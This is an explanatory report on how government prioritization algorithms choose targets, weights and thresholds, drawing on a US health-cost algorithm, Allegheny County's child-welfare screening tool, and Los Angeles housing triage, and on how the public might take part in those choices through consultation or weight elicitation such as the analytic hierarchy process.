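# Public participation in choosing what government algorithms should optimize

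## Where the value choices sit in a government algorithm

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide whom to serve, inspect or investigate first when they cannot deal with everyone at once. The algorithm uses the agency's records to score each person, then ranks people by score. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes schools ranking pupils by their risk of dropping out and homelessness services ranking clients for housing. Every such ranking serves an objective that somebody chose by deciding which outcome to predict, how to weigh one goal against another, and how many mistakes to accept. Public participation means giving people outside the technical team a say in these choices, especially the people whose lives the scores change. That say can range from an invitation to comment to a veto.

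### An inspection office with 1,000 applications

A hypothetical city housing office has 1,000 applications from tenants who believe their homes are making them ill, but its inspectors can examine only 100 homes before winter.

The office has to decide whether to build a model at all. It could instead draw lots, go in order of arrival, let experienced inspectors pick, or ask the council for money to hire more of them. A model's merits depend on which of these it replaces. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022) argue in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* that human decisions carry bias too, so the useful question is whether a model widens or narrows racial disparities relative to the judgment staff would otherwise use.

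If the office goes ahead, it needs a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The office wants healthy homes, and no database has a column for that. So it must use a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for the thing people care about. One candidate is a serious defect that an inspector would confirm. Another is a hospital admission for a breathing illness within a year. Suppose the applications look like this:

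| Applications | Number | Homes with a serious defect | Homes with a hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older buildings, mostly healthy adults | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| Newer buildings, mostly infants or frail older people | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| All others | 800 | 80 | 16 |

If the office uses a model that predicts defects, it sends every inspector to the older buildings, where they find 60 defects and reach 5 households facing a hospital admission. If it uses a model that predicts hospital admissions, it sends them all to the newer buildings, where they find 30 defects but reach 20 such households. Both models can be accurate, and more data would not settle which to use, because the disagreement is over what inspections are for.

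Proxies can also mismeasure what they stand for. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diabetes model. If its developers train it on whether people report a doctor's diagnosis, it will predict diagnosis better than disease, and it may underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. Hospital admissions have the same weakness. A similar problem arises with the input data, the records from which the model calculates each score. If the office uses past complaints, tenants who didn't complain because they feared their landlord will appear safer than they are.

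The office might prefer to combine both targets in an objective function, the formula that the algorithm maximizes. It then needs weights, which set how much each goal counts. If a defect counts 1 and a household reached before an admission counts *a*, visiting the older buildings is worth 60 + 5*a* and visiting the newer ones is worth 30 + 20*a*. The inspectors therefore go to the older buildings when *a* is below 2 and to the newer ones when it is above 2, so whoever sets *a* decides which 100 families get a visit. There are methods for deriving this number from people's stated preferences, but in many offices it will be an analyst's guess.

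Weights can also divide the available places among categories. Moon and Guha compare strict ranking, which serves the top category in full before the next gets anything, with a system that reserves a share for each category. A 60–40 split would give the newer buildings 40 visits, while strict ranking by defects gives them none. They show that under strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can grow without limit as the resource becomes scarcer.

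Next comes the threshold, the score at or above which the office acts. With 100 visits to give out, it is the score of the hundredth application. For the model that predicts defects, the results fall into four cells:

| | Serious defect | No serious defect |
|---|---|---|
| Office visits | 60 true positives | 40 false positives |
| Office does not visit | 110 false negatives | 790 true negatives |

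A false positive is a case that the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is one that it wrongly passes over. True positives and true negatives are the cases it gets right. If the council paid for 200 visits, the inspectors could add the newer buildings and find 30 more defects, but they would also make 70 more fruitless trips. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and who bears it. A fruitless inspection wastes an afternoon, whereas a fruitless fraud investigation burdens a family. Somebody has to decide how bad each error is relative to the other before a formula can turn that judgment into a threshold. What counts as an error also depends on the target. If an unvisited home has sound walls but a baby living there later goes to hospital, the home is a true negative in this table. It would be a false negative if the target were hospital admissions.

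The last choice is the rule for what staff do with a score. A high score may trigger a visit automatically, or the inspector may receive it as advice and may or may not have to explain departing from it. Staff discretion is a limited safeguard against bad design because staff see cases one at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88 percent of its alerts were false positives. Clinicians handling individual alerts could not have seen these error rates.

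### Cost in place of illness

An example from US health care shows that choosing an algorithm's target is a value choice. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Nonprofit hospitals and government agencies built and used similar programs. The patient records date from 2013 to 2015, so the figures don't describe any current product. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper for their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

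The algorithm read a year of insurance claims, excluding race, and predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. Hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, so they could check the scores against both cost and illness. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the care program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably include poorer access to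 care and lower trust in doctors. Any accurate forecast of cost would therefore have ranked Black patients lower, on average, than equally sick White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table shows the results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
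|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A manager could defend any of the three. They differ by a few percentage points in what they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last.

In the same paper, Obermeyer and colleagues measured the size of the disparity with a simulation. They swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly attributes this increase to changing the target from cost to illness, but retraining on illness closed only part of the disparity.

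Under another hospital rule, doctors received background information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enroll them. Of the patients who ended up in the program, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection at each level of the score would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have produced 26.9 percent. Doctors' judgment therefore did very little to offset the target's effect on Black patients' enrollment.

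The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84 percent. This was an experiment, and the product itself had not yet changed. Meanwhile, New York's financial and health regulators opened an investigation into UnitedHealth Group, the program's maker, as FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported. They called the program's results unlawful in the state. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that they asked the company to stop using the program or produce evidence against the study. So *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes too far in presenting this as a case in which no regulator had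 a rule to apply.

Federal rules have changed since, but they address a tool's inputs rather than its target. *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use variables measuring race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A court voided the gender-identity parts of the wider regulation in 2025, but the federal health department confirmed in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) that the other provisions remain in force. Providers would have no duty to identify a tool that used none of the listed variables, however badly its designers had chosen the target. Researchers have also built statistical checks for bad targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests one on this same choice between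 cost and illness, with a sample of 1,024 patients. Such a check can compare possible targets, but people still have to decide which ones to compare.

### Who should choose

The goal in a law or budget is a word like "need" or "risk," and the person who builds the model has to choose a database field that comes close. Councils do not usually vote on this target variable. Cost was an easy choice for the health-care program because insurers record it carefully and the whole industry used it. The Society of Actuaries, for example, judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. An agency that buys software from a vendor may get the target with it. Researchers seem to give the choice little more thought. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, reviewed 75 papers that proposed ways of allocating care, organs, shelter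 or aid. Some put the most vulnerable people first, some those who would benefit most, and some those likely to have the best outcome. These rules can favor different people, yet only about a third of the papers weighed ethical questions in choosing the goal. The review covered published research, so agencies may do better or worse.

The inspection office example supports treating these choices as policy. Accuracy tests could not settle whether to target defects or admissions, and the choice moved all 100 visits from one set of families to another. If the office had written "households with infants first" into its regulations, everyone would have recognized a policy. The same preference in a target variable has the same effect, but fewer people can see it. Moon and Guha accordingly treat ranking tools as policy interventions. Kusner and Loftus go further in a 2020 commentary in *Nature*,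 arguing that developers should work with the people a predictive algorithm is likely to affect, who are best placed to advise on hard ethical questions and on the history behind the data.

The opposing view is that the agency already has a mandate. Voters elect a council, the council funds the agency and can question its director, and the director hires people who know which records to trust. A dozen volunteers at a workshop are accountable to nobody. Expertise also matters, because rules that sound fair can backfire. Coots and colleagues show that screening every racial group for lung cancer at the same rate could harm members of all of them. The political argument predates these algorithms. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, an essay on US antipoverty and urban programs, cites Daniel Patrick Moynihan's claim that city councils represent the community. She also lists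 the objections to giving neighborhoods control, including higher cost, fragmented services, conflict with professional standards, and the risk that new local bosses prove as self-serving as the old ones. She considers these objections serious, but answers them with an example from Adam Walinsky. Residents of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York could always vote in the city, yet their district of 450,000 people had one high school and received no urban renewal money in that program's first 15 years.

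For algorithms, the mandate argument is strongest where elected officials have seen the choice in terms they could dispute. If the council debated whether to target defects or hospital admissions and picked one, a tenant who disagrees has lost a democratic vote. But if an analyst picked one because the hospital data arrived first, the council's mandate covers the decision only formally. The choice could instead be put to the council, or to the public, who may have knowledge that neither councilors nor analysts have.

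Asking the public can mean very different arrangements, which Arnstein ranked on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power citizens hold. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, where officials try to win people over or cure them. Informing, consultation and placation come next. She called all three tokenism because people hear, speak or advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In partnership, citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone. With delegated power, citizens hold most of the seats or a veto, and with citizen control they run the program.

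Her examples show that participation on a low rung can still have an effect. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare checks, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was consultation, and it worked because the officials chose to listen. Philadelphia's residents had more leverage. They threatened to protest against the city's application for federal money, and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and the power to hold up any plan until the city had settled its differences with them. Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification, because neither side is a single bloc and real programs might need 150 rungs. The ladder also ranks arrangements by power alone, so it cannot show whether a higher rung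 produces better decisions.

At the inspection office, informing would mean publishing the target variable. Consultation would mean asking tenants whether defects or admissions matter more, and then letting the office decide. Tenants would have binding authority if the model could not go into use without their vote. The options tenants are offered matter as much as their power over the decision. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children, mostly without knowing what else they could have asked for. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. Tenants would be similarly uninformed if they could choose between two targets but were never told that the city could hire more inspectors.

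## Choosing the outcome to predict: child welfare in Allegheny County and housing in Los Angeles

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When somebody calls the county's hotline about a child, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records and produces a score from 1 to 20. The county has published its methods, an ethical review and outside evaluations, so readers can trace who chose the outcome the score predicts and what part the public played.

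Pennsylvania law requires an investigation within 24 hours if a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. Staff have discretion over the other calls, and between April 2010 and May 2016 they screened out 52 percent of them without opening a full investigation. That figure comes from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a packet of eight reports by the county and the tool's developers, reviewers and evaluators. Staff could already look up a family's history in a county database, but some call screeners told evaluators that they did so for nearly every report, and others for less than half.

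### The first version's two outcomes

In 2014 the county invited proposals for making better use of this data. It received 15 and hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. The county and the team cared about serious harm to children, but they could not measure it directly. Ideally they would have followed children whose families the agency had left alone. But the agency had investigated about half of the calls in its records, and its subsequent actions affected what happened to those children. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were unambiguous but too rare to model. Between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 children died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a call about them. An official finding of maltreatment might have been a usable outcome, but the county had no meaningful definition of one for most of its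 calls.

The developers settled on two proxies and built a model for each. The first model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated the call. Removal from home is the most drastic step in child protection, so the developers took it as a sign that workers had been very worried about a child. About 13 percent of investigated children were in foster care within two years. The second model predicted whether a child would be reported again within two years if the county screened the call out. The developers wanted to spare low-risk families an intrusive investigation, and they reasoned that if nobody called again, screening out was probably right. By that standard the county was often wrong, because 53 percent of the children it screened out were reported again within two years.

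An obvious objection is that the tool would learn to predict the agency's own behavior. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) replies that both outcomes are reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge decides on placement after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, and new reports come from the community. This is less convincing for placement than for reports, because the judge rules only on families that the county investigates and brings to court. The developers themselves had also treated removal as evidence of what child protection workers believed.

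The developers tested more than 800 variables about everyone named in a call, including jail bookings, mental health treatment, food stamps and earlier reports, and kept 112. They ranked children by predicted probability and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5 percent with the highest predicted risk. Because the score is a rank, a 20 does not mean that removal is certain or even likely. The screener saw only one number for the family, the highest score any child received from either model. If one child scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger sibling scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15.

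### The mandatory screen-in

A placement score of 18 or higher triggered a "mandatory screen-in," an instruction to investigate that only a supervisor could override. Other calls carried a label of high, medium or low, which could come from either model. The table's middle three columns describe the historical records the developers used to test the tool. The last column gives the share of calls staff investigated while the first version was in use.

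| Category | Share of referrals | Reported again within two years | Placed in foster care within two years | Investigated, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 29.7% | 1.8% | 31% |
| Medium | 28% | 41.8% | 4.4% | 42% |
| High | 27% | 54.8% | 8.9% | 47% |
| Mandatory | 24% | 46.8% | 22.3% | 61% |

The tool separated families by their chance of removal. Children in the mandatory group were 12 times as likely to enter foster care within two years as children in the low group. Even so, about 78 percent of the mandatory group did not enter foster care in that time, which made them false positives by the tool's own target. The two targets also corresponded to somewhat different families, since new reports were more common in the high group than in the mandatory group.

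The developers had designed the threshold to catch as many deaths and near-deaths as possible, because these mattered most to the county's leaders. The mandatory category covered 49 percent of the 123 referrals in the test data that involved a child who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. The developers used these events as a marker of high-risk families and did not claim that investigating would have prevented them. Some events came before the call, and in only 18 cases did they come more than 50 days after it. The department set the threshold at 18. A lower threshold would have covered more of these events but sent investigators to more homes.

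In practice, supervisors overrode the mandatory rule and screened out more than a third of the calls it covered. Many of these calls involved older children who had a long history of contact with the agency but whose current report did not sound like abuse or neglect to staff. By 2019 the county was considering a stronger rule to bring decisions closer to the score. However, a fault in the first version of the tool had produced wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) used the episode to study how call workers behaved and to argue for keeping people in the decision.

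### Why the county dropped re-referral

In December 2018 the county introduced a second version, which predicts only placement within two years. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give several reasons for no longer predicting re-referral. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which people kept calling about the same issue. Calls to the hotline were also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted calls tended to overrepresent Black children. Screeners often did not think the high-scoring cases needed investigating. When the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added no useful information to the placement model.

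These objections are about what the target stood for, and raising them takes no statistical training. A parent who had been through a bitter custody case could have raised the first one in 2015. But the county attributes the change to staff feedback and the hospital comparison.

Screeners also asked for the score to take the current allegation into account. The developers had left it out of the first version because they wanted the score to capture long-term risk and thought screeners could judge the allegation themselves. The county "yielded" because including it gave screeners more confidence in the score. The second version also stopped using records of public benefits such as food stamps. The stated reason was that the current data no longer matched the data used to build the model, rather than concern about penalizing poverty.

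The mandatory screen-in became a "high-risk protocol," which applied when a family's highest score was 18 or more and a child in the referral was under 16. It covered about 24 percent of referrals, and supervisors could still override it with a written justification. A new "low-risk protocol" recommended screening out families in which every score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. It covered about 4 percent of referrals.

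### Removal described as harm

The county's website now describes the target differently. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years." Another page refers to future involvement in child welfare. The technical report on the second version describes the target as a safety problem serious enough to lead to a court-ordered placement outside the home. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on spotting harmful AI projects before anyone builds them, still gives the target as foster care within two years.

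Harm and removal overlap, but a child may be hurt at home without anybody reporting it, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe with a little more support. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged the concern that their model might be predicting how the system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child, so they linked the scores to records from the children's hospital that most families in the county use.

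The results give the county's wording some support. The odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high for children in high-risk referrals as for other referred children, and the odds of a visit for any injury were 1.73 times as high. The developers also looked at cancer, which a measure of maltreatment risk should not predict, and found no statistically significant link across all children. They concluded that the score was identifying abuse-related injuries only, but their breakdown by race makes that doubtful. Among non-Black children, those in high-risk referrals had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit. That difference was statistically significant and slightly larger than the 1.60 for abusive injury among these children. Something other than maltreatment, perhaps how much contact a family has with public services and hospitals, may explain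 part of the pattern. Among Black children, the link with abusive injury was weaker, at 1.23.

So the score is correlated with harm but is far from a measured probability of it. The wording matters for participation because it determines what people think they are discussing. Few parents would object to a tool that estimates whether a child will be harmed, but if officials told them that it estimates whether a judge will take the child away, they might ask how caseworkers choose which families to bring to court. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, reproduces a plainly worded display that shows workers the chance of foster care placement within two years at each score.

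### What the county put to the public

The county says it held six meetings about the project. At the first three, it collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders." The other three were open meetings about the work so far, the timeline and the results, and the county invited more than 30 groups to them, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It also updated standing bodies such as its Children, Youth and Families Advisory Board. Marc Cherna, then the department's director, later described the launch in a press release as the end of "a lengthy community engagement process." Lipton's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a published request for public records, preserves the release.

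The most detailed public account of the meetings is a January 2018 process evaluation that the county commissioned from the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates. It lists the audience as advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and consumer groups. Parents who had been through an investigation may have come with the consumer groups, but the evaluators don't mention any. People asked whether the tool would collect or share new information about families, and the presenters answered that it used only data the county already held. People also said it might preserve or worsen racial and economic disparities. The presenters answered that, ideally, a consistent tool would leave less room for screeners' implicit bias. One person had to attend several presentations before she understood the subject. Another pointed out that the presentation had not changed in two years.

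In this account, officials explain a design and the audience reacts to it. The evaluators describe no meeting where anyone asked people whether to predict removal, new reports or something else, or how high to set the mandatory threshold. The county and the research team chose the targets, and the department chose the score of 18. In a staff interview before the launch, one administrator worried that the rule would force investigations when nothing the caller said suggested a need for one, a question on which families might also have had views.

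The developers do record community involvement in one design choice, whether the model should use race. After discussions among community stakeholders, staff and researchers, the county decided that the model could use race if doing so substantially improved accuracy. It did not, so the county left race out. Without race as a variable, the Black share of children in the mandatory group was 2.66 times the Black share in the low group, and with race it was 3.76 times. The community helped to answer the question of whether to use race, but that question was already framed around accuracy, and administrators made the final decision with ethics and legal staff.

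Hornby Zeller's evidence that outsiders liked the tool is thin. Four months after launch, the firm interviewed a dozen people, at least half of whom worked for the county. The outsiders came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court, and they reacted positively. The family court judge said she lacked the knowledge to examine the algorithm but trusted the people who had presented it. Another interviewee worked for a foundation that the county had asked to help pay for the project. The firm did not report interviewing any parents. It surveyed call screeners twice, and one said that screeners should have had a say in the design before the launch, as they later did for the second version.

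On Arnstein's ladder, most of this was informing, and some was consultation. The county says feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout. That feedback may have shaped the rules on privacy and access to scores, but the published reports do not trace any change in the target or the threshold to a member of the public.

### The ethical review

Before the launch, the county also commissioned an ethical review from two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017) published the review with a reply and called the reviewers independent. However, the developers' own report lists both as members of the consortium that won the contract.

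Like Rittenhouse and colleagues after them, Dare and Gambrill compared the tool with what staff would do without it, so false positives were not in themselves an objection to it. They thought it mattered that the county would score families only after a call, because a call gives some reason to look into a family's records. Scoring every newborn would have had no such justification. They accepted that racially biased records could make the tool overstate a family's risk. They compared this with police stop-and-search, where biased records lead to more stops, but thought the county's case was different because a high score would lead to a closer look and an offer of help. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against the most accurate instrument, and concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate provided that the county trained its staff, monitored the results and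 paid for effective services.

One such argument is that the tool may accurately predict the wrong outcome. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost accurately but still passed over sick Black patients. Dare and Gambrill did not discuss whether placement was the right outcome to predict. Their reply on race also depends on families experiencing an investigation as help, but about 9 percent of the calls the county investigated under the tool's first version led to a child's removal within 90 days. *AI Mismatches* compares the tool with Hello Baby, a county program that uses a model to find parents of newborns who might want support, which they can decline. With the screening tool, a false positive can lead to an unjust separation, and a false negative can lead to a child's death.

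In its reply the county agreed with the reviewers. It was not concerned about consent and privacy, because screeners could already see all the data. It gave staff three hours of training, restricted the score to screeners and their supervisors, and hired outside evaluators. The reviewers had pointed to evidence that field screens, the home visits that staff make before deciding whether to investigate, reduced racial disparities in screening. The county had required these visits for any child aged 6 or younger. When it launched the tool, it lowered that age to 3 and gave staff more freedom to order visits for older children.

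### What affected families told researchers

Researchers first held workshops with affected families in 2018, after the tool was already in use. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families involved in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. According to Toi Āria, a New Zealand design research group that took part, the main finding was that participants generally distrusted the existing system, which made them less comfortable with algorithms in it. The researchers proposed greater transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable.

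Two of its five authors, Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped develop the Allegheny tool. This may have affected which remedies received attention, though it doesn't discredit what participants said. Better communication would help if families misunderstood the tool, but explaining the score wouldn't address distrust that came from how the agency had treated them.

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton and colleagues asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They ran seven design workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that the models would continue or worsen existing problems. They suggested other uses of data that would support families, as well as alternatives that needed little or no technology. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness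 Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), by Cheng and colleagues, had a narrower focus, combining interviews with an interface through which people could explore a model's predictions and say what they considered fair.

These studies are too small to show what most families in Allegheny County think, but the contrast between the first two is useful. People talked about trust and explanation when researchers asked what would make them comfortable with an algorithm. Some preferred not to have an algorithm when researchers let them question whether to use one at all.

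### Evaluations and the 2023 audit

The strongest evidence in the tool's favor is a Stanford University study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019). It compared about 31,000 children reported in roughly the 18 months before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterward. The tool did not significantly increase the share of children the county investigated, but more of those investigated turned out to need further action. Racial disparities in opening cases shrank. Investigators could not see the scores, so they were not simply deferring to them when they opened a case.

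Other results were less encouraging. Children whom the county screened out were as likely as before to be reported again, and those aged 4 to 6, the group affected by the change to field screens, were slightly more likely. The evaluators found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, but with only 11 screeners, they could have detected only a very large change. The county chose not to run a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, so the comparison cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policies that changed with it.

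*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The county later described a slightly broader measure, which also counted an investigation as accurate if someone reported the child again within 60 days. Both measures depend on what the agency and callers did next, so neither directly measures whether children were safer. The racial gap narrowed because the county opened more cases on white families and investigated Black children at a slightly lower rate. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the additional white families needed and wanted what the agency gave them. For longer-term outcomes, the evaluation set out to see whether later reports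 and removals would fall, so re-referral remained a measure of success even though it was no longer a prediction target.

The developers reported modest accuracy. They measured it by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a child who was later removed from home above one who was not. Random guessing would score 50 percent. They initially reported about 77 percent for the first version's placement model, but the county later corrected this to 70 percent because the developers had put some siblings in both the training and test data. The second version scored 76 percent overall, 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for other children.

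The main critical study is *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit the ACLU published in 2023 with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The county gave the researchers anonymized records and the model's weights. They mostly examined the version in use in July 2021, an update of the second version, and argued that its design choices amounted to policy decisions made without meaningful democratic oversight.

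The auditors' clearest example is the rule that gives a family the highest score of any child on the call. If a caller is worried about a 5-year-old who scores 5, but the child's 10- and 15-year-old siblings score 10 and 18, the family falls under the high-risk protocol because of the 15-year-old. When the auditors scored children individually, the shares of Black and non-Black families were similar at most score levels. Under the household rule, 33 percent of Black households were high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households, and differences in the number of children did not explain the gap. The county had calculated its accuracy figures for individual children, so they did not describe the family scores that screeners saw.

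The audit also tested how much certain records contributed to the model's accuracy. About 27 percent of referrals involving Black households included someone who had ever been in the juvenile probation system, compared with 9 percent of other referrals. Removing juvenile probation records lowered the area under the curve only from 0.739 to 0.737. Records of behavioral health treatment could add up to three points to a person's score but also contributed little to overall accuracy. If a model that counts a parent's mental health treatment against the family is about as accurate as one that doesn't, accuracy gives the county no reason to prefer it. Someone has to decide whether the information is fair to use, and the county could have asked the public. An Associated Press investigation carried by Youth Today found that child welfare algorithms had used factors including disability, poverty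 rates, and whether a mother smoked before pregnancy.

The auditors wrote to the county in January and February 2023 and had received no comment when they published. The evaluation measured what happened after the county introduced a tool that staff could override, while the audit examined the scores themselves, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The ACLU also cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that racial disparities in investigations were smaller because screeners sometimes departed from the tool instead of following it strictly. If so, the favorable results are partly due to staff who ignored the score, and requiring staff to follow it more closely could widen the disparities.

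### The tool in 2026

The county still presents the tool on its website as part of its hotline screening. A third version, in use by 2023, again used records of mental health diagnoses. By then the county had widened its low-risk protocol to families in which every score was 12 or lower and every child was at least 7, so it was recommending against investigation for some families with much younger children than before.

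Challenges to the tool have moved from public meetings to legal complaints. WESA (2023), Pittsburgh's public radio station, carried an Associated Press report that several people had filed civil rights complaints about it in the fall of 2022. Two sources said lawyers in the US Justice Department's civil rights division had urged the complainants to describe their concerns about bias, including against people with disabilities. It is unclear whether the department is still looking into the matter.

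NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of child protection agencies, wrote in April about a family's lawsuit over the removal of their child. The family's lawyer alleges that the county has an unconstitutional policy of ending the parental rights of people with intellectual disabilities. The defendants are all people, but the lawyers also say a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The court has not established this. If it happened, it would be hard to reconcile with the county's assurance in 2019 that only screeners and their supervisors could see a score. It would also mean the parents learned of the prediction only when they were losing their child, with no chance to question it earlier.

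### The Los Angeles housing survey

When Los Angeles redesigned the triage survey that helps decide which homeless people get housing first, people who had experienced homelessness sat on an advisory board. They were more closely involved than the parents in Allegheny County are known to have been, but it is unclear whether the board influenced which outcome the new survey predicts. Its members could have improved the survey by making the questions less intrusive or easier to answer, and still had no influence over whom it ranks first.

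Allegheny County's housing tool shows what that second kind of influence would involve. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes three models, each predicting one outcome for a person over the next 12 months: a jail stay, a publicly funded hospital stay for mental health or addiction, or four or more publicly funded emergency room visits. The county combines the predictions into a score from 1 to 10. A woman who sleeps in her car to escape a violent partner and avoids both hospitals and the police could easily get a low score. People who have been homeless might say that her danger should count for more than another person's emergency room visits. To act on that advice, the designers would have to change what the models predict, not just improve the questions.

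## Turning people's preferences into weights

Suppose people who had been homeless told Allegheny County that danger from a violent partner should count for more than a visit to the emergency room. The county would still have to decide how much more. Few people could say offhand whether danger deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but most can say which of two things matters more to them. In preference elicitation, researchers therefore ask people to compare attributes, individual cases or the results of whole policies, and then calculate weights from the answers.

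### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977, people compare attributes two at a time. For each pair, they say which attribute matters more if all else is equal, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (the strongest preference). Alcorn reports in *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* that the US transplant network has used the method to consult people about allocating lungs, kidneys and pancreases.

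A respondent might rank candidates for a donated organ by medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, and distance from the donor. She considers urgency three times as important as survival and five times as important as distance, and survival twice as important as distance. Each cell in the table below gives the importance of the row relative to the column, so the cells below the diagonal hold the reciprocals of her answers.

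| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For urgency that is the cube root of 15, or 2.47. The three means add up to 3.80, and dividing each by that total gives weights that add up to 1. (Saaty's own procedure uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are only three attributes.)

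Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is 3 times as important as survival, and survival twice as important as distance, then urgency should be 3 × 2 = 6 times as important as distance, but she said 5. The weights are therefore a compromise, making urgency 2.8 times as important as survival and 5.3 times as important as distance, and survival 1.9 times as important as distance. Saaty's consistency ratio compares a respondent's inconsistency with that of random answers, and analysts usually accept up to 10 percent. Hers is below 1 percent. Someone who preferred urgency to survival by 3, survival to distance by 2, and distance to urgency by 5 would have circular preferences. The calculation would still produce weights of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.44, and without the consistency check nobody would notice that they were meaningless.

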